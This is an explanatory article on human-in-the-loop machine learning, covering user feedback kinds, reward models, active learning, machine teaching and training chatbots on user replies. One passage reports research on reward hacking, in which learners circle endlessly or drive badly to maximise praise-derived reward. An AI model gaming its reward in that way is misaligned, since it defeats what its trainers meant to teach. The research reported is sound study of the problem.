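# Human-in-the-loop machine learning: user feedback, visible learning and human override

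## What keeping a person in the learning loop means

Human-in-the-loop machine learning is machine learning in which people's input repeatedly shapes a model, during training or after release. Examples include an email program that sorts better after each correction, a music service that adjusts its suggestions when a listener skips a song, and a chatbot that its developers retrain on users' ratings. This input is called user feedback, which is anything a user says or does in response to a system's output that can serve as evidence of how good the output was.

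### Models, labels and rewards

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as the text of an email, and returns an output, such as the name of a folder. Programmers choose the function's general form, which contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training algorithm then sets the parameters by working through examples, called the training data, so programmers do not write out the model's rules. A simple email sorter may have a few thousand parameters; a large neural network has billions. Each example often comes with the right answer, called a label, such as the folder a message belongs in. A person usually has to supply the label. Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, liken training to human learning because the algorithm comes to represent a concept through repeated exposure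 to samples of it.

Reinforcement learning doesn't use labels. Instead, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training shifts its behaviour toward actions that bring more reward over time. Normally an expert defines the reward in advance, but for many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer, nobody can write the definition down. Reinforcement learning from human feedback avoids this problem by learning the reward as well. People state which outputs they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the main model is trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes this method as a way of aligning a system with human values.

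### One turn of the loop

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants her email program to file incoming messages. She keeps a folder for her project, one for the office sports pool, and one for each colleague she works with closely. Mail from her colleague Bob should go to the sports folder if it mentions hockey, to the project folder if it concerns the project, and to the "Bob" folder otherwise.

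Suppose Bob writes about tonight's hockey game and the program outputs a decision to put the message in the "Bob" folder. Alice reacts by dragging it to the "sports" folder. The software then interprets her action, usually by treating the message as a new training example with the label "sports". In the update step, the training algorithm recomputes the parameters with that example included. The program sorts Bob's next message with the new parameters, and the cycle repeats.

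The interpretation step is where things can go wrong, and a little arithmetic shows how. Kulesza and colleagues' own prototype uses a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that scores each folder by multiplying the folder's share of all filed mail by the probability of each word in the message, given that folder. The word probabilities are parameters, and they come from counting:

P(word | folder) = (times the word occurs in the folder + 1) / (all words in the folder + distinct words in all folders)

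In an invented example, the mailbox contains 1,000 distinct words. The sports folder holds 500 words in all, including "hockey" four times and "Bob" not at all. The probability of "hockey" in sports mail is then 5/1,500 and that of "Bob" is 1/1,500. Alice now drags in a 50-word message from Bob that contains "hockey" twice and his name once. The probabilities become 7/1,550 and 2/1,550, so "hockey" has gone up by about a third and "Bob" has almost doubled. Alice was making a point about hockey, but the bigger proportional change was to Bob's name, which will now count for more toward the sports folder in every message he sends, whatever it is about.

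More examples would eventually fix this, since Bob's project mail would go into other folders and his name would no longer be evidence for any one folder. But Kulesza and colleagues point out that Alice does not have enough mail from Bob, and by the time she does, the hockey season may be over. Their remedy is to show her the words behind each prediction and let her edit them. Dudley and Kristensson treat the difficulty as general, since a person may sort things by features that the system cannot represent at all. They add that a lack of correction is also ambiguous. If Alice leaves a message where it is, she may agree with the choice, or she may never have looked at it.

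### Two loops with the same name

When Alice dragged the message, she overrode the program's decision about it and gave the program an example that changed how it will treat later messages. The override is part of what can be called the decision loop, in which a person approves or overrules single outputs, while the example is part of the training loop, in which a person's input changes the model. A mail program could offer one loop without the other. It could move the message and learn nothing, or it could ask Alice to label fifty old messages at set-up, which would train the model without deciding anything about today's mail.

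Medical imaging has examples of each arrangement. Clinicians correct a computer's outline of an organ or tumour by marking where it is wrong, and Sporring (2026) observes in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* that the same mark may refine the current outline, train a model for later images, or do both. With Segment Anything, a general-purpose image model, extra marks improve the current outline without changing the model's parameters. BIFSeg changes its parameters in response to a scribble, but only to fit the current image, so updating a model's parameters does not always carry over to the next patient. In RootPainter3D, corrections fix the current outline and also train the model for later images. One physician used it to outline 933 hearts in CT scans while the model trained, and the last ten took an average of 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds by hand.

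"Human in the loop" can refer to either loop, and the meaning depends largely on the field. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, notes that the phrase often refers to interactive training, where the system takes human input in order to improve. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) defines it as building human oversight into AI decision-making, which it says can range from trivial monitoring to real involvement. Legal writing also tends to use the term for decision-making. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) applies it to people who make decisions with algorithms, from drone strikes to cancer diagnoses. The European Union's expert group on AI, in guidelines reproduced in *Human Agency and Oversight*, uses it to mean that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of a system, but concedes that this is often neither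 possible nor desirable.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the confusion does harm. Their title is modelled on "greenwashing", and they complain that vendors and commentators mention a human in the loop to make a decision system sound safe without saying what the human does. A nominal human may also be enough to take a system outside some protections in EU data law, which apply only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing. Wilson and colleagues accept that training is a loop, since people's input comes back to them as changes in the system's behaviour, but they insist that learning loops are not designed to provide oversight. Anyone who meets the phrase "human in the loop" should ask, "is it learning or decision-making?"

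That is good advice, and Alice's case shows that the answer can be "both". But a system that does one job well may do the other badly. A program may learn a great deal from corrections even if its users let most of its errors through, and a careful reviewer may catch every error of a model that never improves. Wilson and colleagues also hold that interactive learning systems are nowhere near deployment in consequential settings. One physician's annotation of 933 hearts weakens that claim a little, though such a project is a long way from routine care.

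### From Crayons to a definition

Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen of Brigham Young University gave the training loop its usual name, interactive machine learning. They wanted designers with no knowledge of image processing to be able to build interfaces that respond to a camera, for instance by following the user's hand. Their paper *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003) proposed that users train a classifier, view its results and correct them. A classifier is a model that assigns inputs to categories, here pixels to "skin" or "background". Their companion paper from the same year, *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, describes a program called Crayons that uses this approach.

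In Crayons, a designer loads some photographs and paints a few pixels as skin and a few as background. Crayons fits a classifier to the painted pixels and colours the rest of the image with its predictions. In the hand-tracking example, the first classifier labelled too much of the image as background, so the designer marked more pixels as skin. The next classifier caught most of the hand but also labelled some of the background as skin, which a third round of painting fixed. Fails and Olsen wanted the whole job to take minutes rather than the weeks or months that tuning a classifier by hand could take. They thought retraining had to finish within one to three seconds to keep the process interactive, which ruled out the neural networks of the day. They chose decision trees, which classify by a sequence of simple tests and can quickly discard unhelpful features.

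Fails and Olsen also argued that when training is fast and the designer can repaint any mistake, good performance on new data matters less than machine-learning researchers usually assume. Their own user test gives some reason to doubt this. According to Sporring's summary, ten users trained a skin classifier until it agreed with a reference on 97.5% of the image. They needed three to four minutes with the algorithm that generalised better, and more than ten with the one that trained faster. The test was small and came without confidence intervals, but a threefold gap is hard to ignore. Presumably the slower algorithm saved time overall because it made fewer mistakes on unpainted pixels for users to find and fix.

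A decade later, *Power to the People* (2014), by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, gave the field the definition that most later work cites or adapts. It starts with a project that lacked interactivity, in which machine-learning practitioners clustered protein structures and then met with biochemists, who would object that two proteins did not belong together or that a cluster was too small. The practitioners then adjusted the settings and brought new clusters to the next meeting. Frustrated with this process, they developed algorithms to let people try out many clusterings in a single sitting.

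Amershi and colleagues distinguish interactive machine learning by its updates, which are rapid (the model changes immediately after the user's input), focused (only a particular aspect of the model changes) and incremental (no single update changes the model drastically). Users can see what one action did before choosing the next, so even someone with no training in machine learning can steer a model by trial and error. This standard is demanding, and Alice's email sorter doesn't fully meet it. The sorter can update at once and in small steps, but when Alice dragged Bob's message, she shifted the count of every word in it, so that update was hardly focused.

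The definition also leaves out much of human-in-the-loop learning in the broader sense, including two kinds of system that learn from their users. Amershi and colleagues set aside systems that adapt to people's clicks without their knowledge. The definition also doesn't fit a chatbot that its developers retrain in large batches on thousands of people's preferences, because the updates are not rapid or focused from the point of view of any one person who gave feedback.

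### Who controls the learning

Surveys commonly divide the field by who is in control, and *Interactive Training* (2025) repeats this division. In active learning, the algorithm is in control and selects examples for people to label. Alice's program might show her the ten messages whose labels it predicted with the least confidence. In interactive machine learning, the person has more control. Alice reviews the results, responds to whatever she thinks needs fixing, and can do more than label examples. In machine teaching, a person who knows the subject runs the process and decides what the model should learn and in what order.

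Simard, Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft argued for this last approach in *Machine Teaching* (2017). They define machine-learning research as trying to make the learner better, and machine-teaching research as trying to make the teacher more productive. In one of their examples, a teacher building a classifier for web pages about gardening first labels the pages of botanical gardens as gardening, then decides that they are not. An ordinary learning algorithm treats the labels as fixed truth, so the teacher has to find and relabel every such page. If the teacher had set up botanical gardens as a sub-concept from the start, one change to the structure would have been enough. This extra structure makes it easier for teachers to change their minds, though it does not help the algorithm.

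These categories are better suited to describing who makes a particular choice than to describing whole products. In corrective image work, as Sporring notes, the system may propose which part of the image to look at while the person decides where to mark it, which combines active learning with teaching. Who makes the choices also matters to the people involved. Amershi and colleagues report a study in which people taught a robot by example. The robot learned faster when it chose the examples, but its constant questions annoyed people, and some said they lost track of what they were teaching. AI agents can also share control with people. *Interactive Training* describes a framework in which both can step into a training run and adjust it.

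Alice's mailbox is a small case, but it raises three questions that determine how valuable human-in-the-loop learning is. The first is whether her feedback carries useful information, since the program can misread a drag and her silence can mean almost anything. The second is whether she should be able to see what the program learned from her feedback. Researchers have worked much harder on explaining systems to users than on letting users change them. *From Explainable to Interactive AI* (Raees, Meijerink and colleagues, 2024) found only a handful of studies that let people modify how a system works, and found recent research on active interaction mostly in low-risk areas such as education and leisure. The third question is whether Alice should have the last word when she and the program disagree about where a message belongs. The answer hardly matters for a misfiled note about hockey, but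 the same question comes up when a doctor disagrees with a diagnostic model that is right more often than the doctor is.

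## Kinds of user feedback and what each tells the learner

When Alice dragged Bob's message into the sports folder, she gave the email program the right answer but not the reason for it. She could instead have given the program's choice one star, told the program to ignore Bob's name, or left the message where it was and read it there. Each reaction would have given the training algorithm different evidence and required a different amount of effort from her.

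Two distinctions help to sort these options. Explicit feedback is a reaction that a person gives on purpose as a judgment, such as a rating, while implicit feedback is evidence that developers read from behaviour, such as keeping an edit or leaving the page. Instance-level feedback judges one output or example ("this message belongs in Sport"), while feature-level feedback corrects the reasons a model uses ("ignore this word"). Most of what users supply falls into seven kinds:

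| Kind | What the person does | What it reveals | What it leaves open | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Names the right answer for an example | The category of that example | Why the answer is right | Seconds each, but a model may need hundreds |
| Rating | Scores one output, with a thumb or stars | Roughly how good it seemed | What was good or bad about it, and what three stars mean to this person | One click |
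| Pairwise preference | Picks the better of two outputs | Their order | How much better the winner is, and whether either is any good | Reading both |
| Correction | Changes an output into an acceptable one | What was wrong, and one acceptable replacement | Whether the fix applies only here or as a rule | Anything from a drag to a rewrite |
| Demonstration | Performs the task | One complete way of doing it | Which steps matter, and how to recover from a mistake | The time and skill the task takes |
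| Feature-level advice | Names the evidence that should count | A reason that may cover many examples | How much weight the reason deserves | Some grasp of how the model works |
| Behavioural trace | Carries on using the system | What the person did next | Why | None |

Feedback that takes little effort to give tends to be ambiguous. A listener may skip a song because she dislikes it or because she heard it twice that morning, and reactions in chat logs are similarly ambiguous. One action can also give more than one kind of feedback. Alice's drag was both a correction and a label, but the stored label doesn't record that the program had wrongly chosen the "Bob" folder.

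### From choices to a reward

Chatbot developers rely heavily on pairwise preferences. Writing an ideal answer is slow, and people use rating scales differently, so one person's four stars may be another's three. Saying which of two answers is better is easier. But reinforcement learning needs a number for each output, the reward signal, and a choice between two answers isn't a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that every output has a hidden score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

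P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^-(rA - rB))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives 50%. If A is ahead by 1, e^-1 is about 0.37, so the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Nobody can observe the scores, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to estimate them. They often start from a language model and replace its last layer, so that it reads a prompt with a response and outputs one number. Then they collect people's choices between responses. Ranking four responses yields six pairs. For each pair, the reward model scores both responses, and the formula turns the scores into a probability for the choice the person made. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability.

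Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. If the person picks A, the penalty is 0.31, and the algorithm pushes the scores slightly further apart. If the person picks B, the penalty is 1.31, and the algorithm pushes the other way almost three times as strongly (0.73 against 0.27). If 73 of 100 people choose A, the pushes cancel at a gap of about 1, since 73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73. A single choice therefore gives only the order of A and B, and the size of the gap comes from how often people disagree.

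A gap of zero between two scores can mean that nobody cares which answer they get, or that half the people badly want A and the other half badly want B. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. When a person compares two terrible answers, one still wins, and the data don't show that both were terrible.

### Who bothers to respond

A reward model also learns only from people who gave feedback. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 satisfied users and 100 dissatisfied users in a day. If 2% of the satisfied users click thumbs up and 20% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs down, the developers see 20 votes of each kind, even though 91% of users were satisfied.

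More votes won't help, because ten times as many users would produce a split of 200 to 200. The developers could recover the true numbers by dividing the votes by the two response rates, but to learn those rates they would have to know what the silent users thought. Votes can still reveal a change in satisfaction. If an update leaves 900 users satisfied and 200 dissatisfied, the same rates give 18 votes up and 40 down. The share of positive votes drops from 50% to 31%, while satisfaction falls from 91% to 82%, so the votes show the right direction but greatly exaggerate the fall.

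Even that comparison assumes that people stay equally willing to click, and small changes to a screen can alter how willing they are. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment on the film site MovieLens in which users rated more films after the site told them how much their ratings would help others. They rated still more when the message was about helping people with similar tastes instead of the whole community. Adding such a message changes who votes as well as how many people do.

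### Letting the learner choose the examples

Labels don't have this problem if somebody decides in advance which examples people will label. In active learning, the algorithm chooses the examples, most often by uncertainty sampling. Alice labels a few messages, and the program trains on them. It then computes the probability that each unlabelled message belongs in the sports folder. It can file a message at 97% or 4% with some confidence, but not one at 52%, so it shows her the message closest to 50%. She labels it, and the program retrains and recomputes the probabilities. This repeats until Alice wants to stop or the program stops improving on a set of test messages.

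In an idealised case, this can reduce the number of labels needed from 1,000 to about 10. Suppose the program orders 1,000 messages from the lowest share of sporting words to the highest, and every message from some unknown point upwards belongs in the sports folder. If Alice says message 500 belongs there, all the messages above it do too, so the boundary must be at or below 500. The program then asks her about the middle message of those that remain. Each answer halves the possibilities, and about 10 answers are enough because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024.

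Real mail doesn't line up so neatly, and even when it does, one wrong answer can cause many errors. Suppose the true boundary is at message 301, and Alice mistakenly answers "no" to message 500. The program now looks only above 500, where every answer is "yes", so it settles on 501 as the boundary and misfiles 200 messages. Choosing examples in batches causes a different problem, since the ten most uncertain messages may be near-copies of one another.

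### Active learning in the era of large models

Evidence from practice suggests a more modest benefit than a hundredfold saving. For *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), Romberg, Schröder and colleagues surveyed 144 people who work on language technology and collected details of 33 active-learning projects with human labellers since 2020. Respondents judged 91% of the projects successful but found active learning itself effective in only 67%, so some projects evidently succeeded without much help from it. Uncertainty sampling was the most common method. Most projects used language models, but usually small ones such as BERT, and only two used a model with a billion parameters or more.

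Complaints had changed little since a similar survey in 2009. People still found active learning complicated to set up, doubted that it would save money, and lacked good tools. The share of respondents who had used it was 20% in 2009 and 44% (63 of 144) in the new survey, but the difference may not reflect growth. To get enough replies, Romberg and colleagues emailed 601 people who had published papers on active learning. They acknowledge that this may have biased the sample, a problem that thumbs-up ratings share. Over half of the respondents would accept a wait of a day between rounds of labelling, whereas Fails and Olsen wanted interactive machine learning systems to retrain within three seconds.

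In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied the idea to other choices involving large models. *From Selection to Generation*, a survey of the field by Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), is named for the shift from picking existing examples towards having a language model generate them. *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning* (2026) is about choosing worked examples to put in a model's prompt, which steer its answers without changing any parameters. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) is about evaluation rather than training, and aims to estimate a model's performance from few labels. Neyman allocation is a statistical rule that assigns more labels where results vary more. If a model is right 99% of the time on one topic and 50% on another of equal size, the rule gives the harder topic about five times as many labels.

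No selection method is best in every case. *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (2025) found that success depends on the quality of the embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents each text. This seems plausible because a method that selects unusual or borderline texts needs embeddings that place similar texts close together.

### Teachers who are not oracles

Active-learning theory treats the person who answers the learner's questions as an oracle, a source that is always available and supplies only labels. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) reports that most of the published savings in labelled examples came from experiments with an automated oracle. In its own experiment, 24 people took that role and taught a robot called Simon simple concepts by placing pairs of paper shapes in front of it. A "house", for example,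 was a pink triangle on top of a square of any colour, and the sizes didn't matter. Simon's software kept every definition that fitted the examples so far and looked for a pair that those definitions would classify differently. In its four modes, Simon asked no questions, asked after every example, asked only under certain conditions, or asked only when the teacher invited a question.

All three questioning modes produced more accurate models from fewer examples than the silent mode did. When the robot, Simon, asked no questions, only six of the 24 people taught it the concept exactly, although there were just 552 possible pairs, and many overestimated how much it had learned. Questions didn't save time, however, because people went on teaching after Simon had already learned the concept.

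Some participants complained of being bombarded or sidelined, the annoyance that Amershi and colleagues stress. But participants rated all three questioning modes as more enjoyable than the silent one, and one said that constant questions made teaching "really easy because I didn't have to think". Though meant as praise, this comment also points to a problem, because a teacher who stops thinking also stops contributing her own examples. When Cakmak and colleagues made participants choose between the two restrained modes, two-thirds preferred to decide for themselves when Simon could ask. Everyone taught the silent robot first, so their lack of practice may partly explain why it did poorly.

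The kind of question a learner asks also matters. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) distinguish questions about labels (is this a house?), demonstrations (how would you do it from here?) and features (does the colour matter?). A learner that uses uncertainty sampling asks only for labels, but when Cakmak and Thomaz had volunteers play the robot, about 82% of the volunteers' questions were about features, according to Neuroscience News' *Teach Your Robot Well*.

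#### Praise that misleads

People may reward a learner even when it is doing badly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to train Sophie, a character in a simulated kitchen, to bake a cake. They could send her only positive or negative messages, which the learning algorithm treated as rewards for what she had just done. On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive, and most people gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was mostly making mistakes. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage her, or stopped criticizing her because she showed no reaction to it.

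People also used rewards to send messages that the algorithm could not interpret. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. No correct step could have earned this reward, so they were presumably telling Sophie to pick the object up. Amershi and colleagues report that Sophie learned significantly better when Thomaz and Breazeal later gave people a proper way to send such guidance.

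Knox and Stone (2014) showed in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* how excess praise can ruin training. They looked at 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers were praising programs that could not clear ten lines a game.

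The damage depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by the discount factor t times. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in ten steps, each of which earns a reward of 1, and the task then ends. It could also walk in a circle forever, earning an average of 0.5 a step from a trainer's mix of praise and criticism. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 and reaching the goal only about 9.6, so the robot keeps circling to avoid ending the rewards. With a discount factor of 0.5, circling is worth 1 and reaching the goal about 2, so the robot goes to the goal.

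Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem, and they found it in practice. They used the records of the 19 people who had trained the car to build 19 models, each predicting one person's rewards, then had a learning program maximise those predicted rewards. Without discounting, all 19 models led to the worst possible driving, and the program collected more predicted reward than when it drove well. This is an early example of reward hacking, which means raising the reward signal without doing what it was meant to measure. The trainers had been reacting to a short-sighted program, and might have given harsher feedback if they had watched a car that never arrived, though Knox and Stone doubt that this would be enough.

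One remedy is a low discount factor, which earlier researchers had used without identifying this reason. Another is to let the task continue after each success, so that reaching the goal no longer ends the reward. This worked well in a small grid world, but the problem returned when the program updated its estimates mainly for places near its current position, as it might have to in a larger task. Pairwise preferences avoid this bias because a rater who likes everything must still pick one of the two.

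#### People who want to explain

Labels also leave out much of what people know. In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007) gave 13 students printed emails from a mailbox at the energy company Enron, along with the folder a program had chosen for each email and an explanation of the choice. The students could write down any suggestions for improving the program. They made 331 suggestions, 53% of which were about which words the program should consider. Other suggestions were to give some words more weight, to treat a first and last name as a unit, or to file a reply with the message it answered. Stumpf and colleagues judged that existing methods could use roughly half of the suggestions, including 24% that needed common-sense knowledge about topics. Filing replies with their originals would have required a different design, because the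 program looked at one message at a time.

When the students disagreed with the program, they were usually right. They disagreed in 28% of all cases, and were right in 22% and wrong in 6%, where "right" meant agreeing with the mailbox's owner. Alice would presumably do better with her own mail. The way a system asks for labels also affects their accuracy. Amershi and colleagues describe two studies in which people labelled most accurately when they saw enough context and the system's own prediction, but not how uncertain it was. It is a little surprising that the extra information didn't help, and a designer would have had to test it to find out.

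### When the person chooses the lessons

Machine teaching lets people do more than ordinary active learning, where they only label the examples the learner asks about. Simard and colleagues list five things a teacher can do: select examples, label them, state how labels relate to each other, supply features, and break a concept into simpler ones.

Selection matters most when the important examples are rare. A teacher building a classifier for recipe pages might search for "source of proteins" and come across recipes for insects. If ten of 100,000 pages are insect recipes, a random sample of 1,000 has about a one in ten chance of containing any. Uncertainty sampling may do no better, because it selects only pages the model scores near 50%, and a model trained without insect recipes can be confidently wrong about them. The teacher knows such pages might exist and can search for them.

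Breaking a concept into simpler features can let a model learn a rule it otherwise could not. Suppose Alice wants a folder for messages that mention hockey or the project, but not both. A model that adds up points for each word cannot represent this rule, however many labels she gives it, because if either word alone earns enough points, the two together earn even more. But if she adds a third feature, "mentions both", the model can give one point to each word and subtract two when both appear. The total is then 1 for either word alone and 0 for neither or both.

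A teacher can also judge features by what she knows of the world. In a small training set, the word "the" may happen to separate recipes from other pages better than the word "recipe" does, but a person knows that "recipe" will work better on new pages. Simard and colleagues conclude that features chosen this way are immune to over-training (fitting accidents of the training data). That claim is too strong if the teacher picks features by studying the model's mistakes on the training data, as teachers often do.

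A larger doubt is whether ordinary people can do all this. Simard and colleagues hope for tens of millions of teachers who know a subject but not machine learning. But they also observe that decomposing a problem is a learned skill, and that a bright student can pick up a programming language in two weeks and still have no idea how to begin writing Tetris. Their paper proposes a programme but doesn't test it on users. CueFlik, an image classifier that people train by example, provides some support for one part of the programme, the idea that teachers must be able to change their minds. Amershi and colleagues report that users who could undo their steps and return to earlier models ended up with better models in the same amount of time. One participant said that working without these features felt a little like typing without a backspace key.

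When labelled data are practically limitless, as in click prediction or speech recognition, Simard and colleagues think effort may be better spent on a powerful learning algorithm than on teaching.

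## Whether users' reactions teach a deployed model anything new

A chatbot in wide use collects reactions in practically limitless numbers. People ask for changes, point out errors, repeat themselves and occasionally say thank you. Developers have started to train on this material: Cursor, a code editor, updates its model from what users do with its output, and OpenAI drew on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for a 2025 update to GPT-4o. The argument for doing so has four premises:

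1. The user knows something that the model lacks.
2. The user's reaction reveals it.
3. A program can read the reaction correctly.
4. Developers' evaluations can detect the resulting gain.

If any of the first three fails, the model learns nothing or learns something false. If only the last fails, the model improves, but its developers may discard the improvement.

### What people write back

Most of the evidence comes from two public chat datasets. WildChat has over a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people compare chatbots, so more of its users are testing the models than doing their own work.

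Researchers disagree about how much feedback these logs contain. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 82% expressed no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations from the two collections by hand. In their WildChat sample, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback. That sample is small, and the two papers also define feedback differently. Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information, such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", as negative feedback, while Peng and colleagues looked for explicit judgments.

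Praise is rare in all the counts. As *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out, a user copies an answer only if she likes it and also bothers to copy it, so her silence doesn't show what she thought of it. Thumbs-up ratings have the same selection problem. Researchers are looking for signals that take users no effort, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) found that mouse movements and gaze predicted people's preferences better than answer length did.

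### What the user knows and the model lacks

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested the first premise by damaging good answers and asking models to repair them. They took 500 hard questions on subjects such as programming and mathematics, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. A second model made four flawed versions of each answer by swapping a cause with its effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing a name or number with a wrong one, or reversing a logical condition. In one deletion, a database command for removing inactive accounts lost the clause about inactivity, so it would delete every account. The second model also wrote a complaint from an imaginary user who had noticed the flaw.

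A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised the answers, once with the complaint and once without. The large model fixed 86% of the flaws without the complaint and 96% with it. The small model's rate rose from less than half to about 80%. Telling the large model only that the answer was wrong raised its rate to 90%, so about a third of the complaint's benefit came from indicating that a flaw existed.

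The imaginary user was always right, however, and real users aren't. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations:

| Model | Issues fixed without feedback | Issues fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 70% | 89% |
| Small | 26% | 53% |

These gains are large, but the measure is biased towards feedback. An "issue" here is whatever the user complained about, and a model given the complaint will address it more often. If the user was mistaken, a revision that adopts the mistake can still count as a fix. A third model classified the fixes, and it agreed poorly with human annotators on the real conversations. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 on the damaged answers but only 0.24 on the real data. The direction of the result is believable, but the exact percentages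 are unreliable.

Whether users notice errors depends partly on how much they trust the system. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. In a survey reported in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% of respondents said they always verify factual content, though people may overstate such habits. One respondent worried that a chatbot that learned directly from users would pick up misinformation.

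Users are more reliable about what they want. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. No model could have inferred that from the request, and it would be wrong to apply the preference to everyone who asks for pasta. When they had a model sort real feedback, it classified only 48% as applying to anyone who asked the same question, so roughly half of what users taught was about themselves. That half should stay useful as models improve, but corrections of plain errors may become less useful, since the large model already found most of those errors unaided.

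### From a reply to a training example

A reply such as "add some statistics" is neither a label nor a reward, so developers have to convert it into a training signal. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this, together called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI).

The first method, user-guided rewrites, uses a language model to find messages in which the user asks again and adds a correction or a further demand. The chatbot model rewrites its earlier answer accordingly, and the two answers become a preference pair, with the rewrite marked as preferred. The second method, user-based rewards, also works for requests that got no follow-up. A model summarises what a user seems to like, based on past conversations. The chatbot model then generates 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them using that summary,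 and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair.

Both methods train on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but needs no reward model for the training step itself. The score of an answer is

r = β × ln(p_new / p_old)

where p_new is the answer's probability under the model in training, p_old is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a constant. If training has doubled the probability of the rewrite and halved that of the original answer, the gap between their scores is β × ln 4. With β at 0.1, the formula then gives the rewrite a 53% chance of being preferred, so the algorithm still has reason to push the two further apart.

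Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on WildChat. They then had OpenAI's o3 act as the user and compare the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before this training, 52.0% after training on rewrites guided by user feedback, and 46.3% after training on rewrites that ignored the feedback. So only about six points of the almost 20-point gain came from what users had said, and the rest came from training on second attempts. In a check with ten human judges, both versions of their method, RLHI, beat the original Llama model in more than 70% of comparisons.

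Filtering out low-quality data, including rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, mattered even more. Without the filter, the gain Jin and colleagues measured on their user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. Much of the gain arguably came from the reward model, which had been trained on ordinary preference data. RLHI also raised average accuracy on four mathematical reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, using simulated users who pointed to a faulty step without correcting it. Human annotators had already marked that step, so the simulated users couldn't be wrong about it.

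*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model using users' dissatisfaction, which was more common than satisfaction in its WildChat data (12% of conversations versus 5%). In each training pair, the rejected answer is a real one that displeased a user. The current model writes the preferred answer after reading the complaint and an instruction to improve. DPO then updates the model, which writes new preferred answers for the next round. Pairing real rejected answers with newly written ones keeps the two from becoming too similar to learn from, a known problem when a model generates both.

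DRIFT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, and a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 55.1 to 58.4. On AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark, the smaller model's win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but only from 39.7% to 42.7% after a correction for judges' preference for long answers. DRIFT did better than two rival methods, but both used the model's own answers as the rejected examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using users' complaints from the effect of rejecting an older chatbot's answers.

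#### Hindsight without pairs

Two methods from March 2026 use the reply more directly. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the case of a user who asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she said yes or no only. Their program shows the model the original request again, this time with the objection attached, and recomputes the probability of each word (strictly, each token) in the original answer. The training signal for a word is

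ln(probability with the user's reply / probability without it)

Suppose the probability of adding a comma after "YES" falls from 0.6 to 0.1 when the model is also given the user's objection. The signal is then ln(0.1/0.6), or about -1.8, so training makes the comma less likely. If the user had instead asked for 27 × 4, the probabilities would hardly change and the model would learn almost nothing. The method therefore has some protection against irrelevant replies but none against bad ones, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

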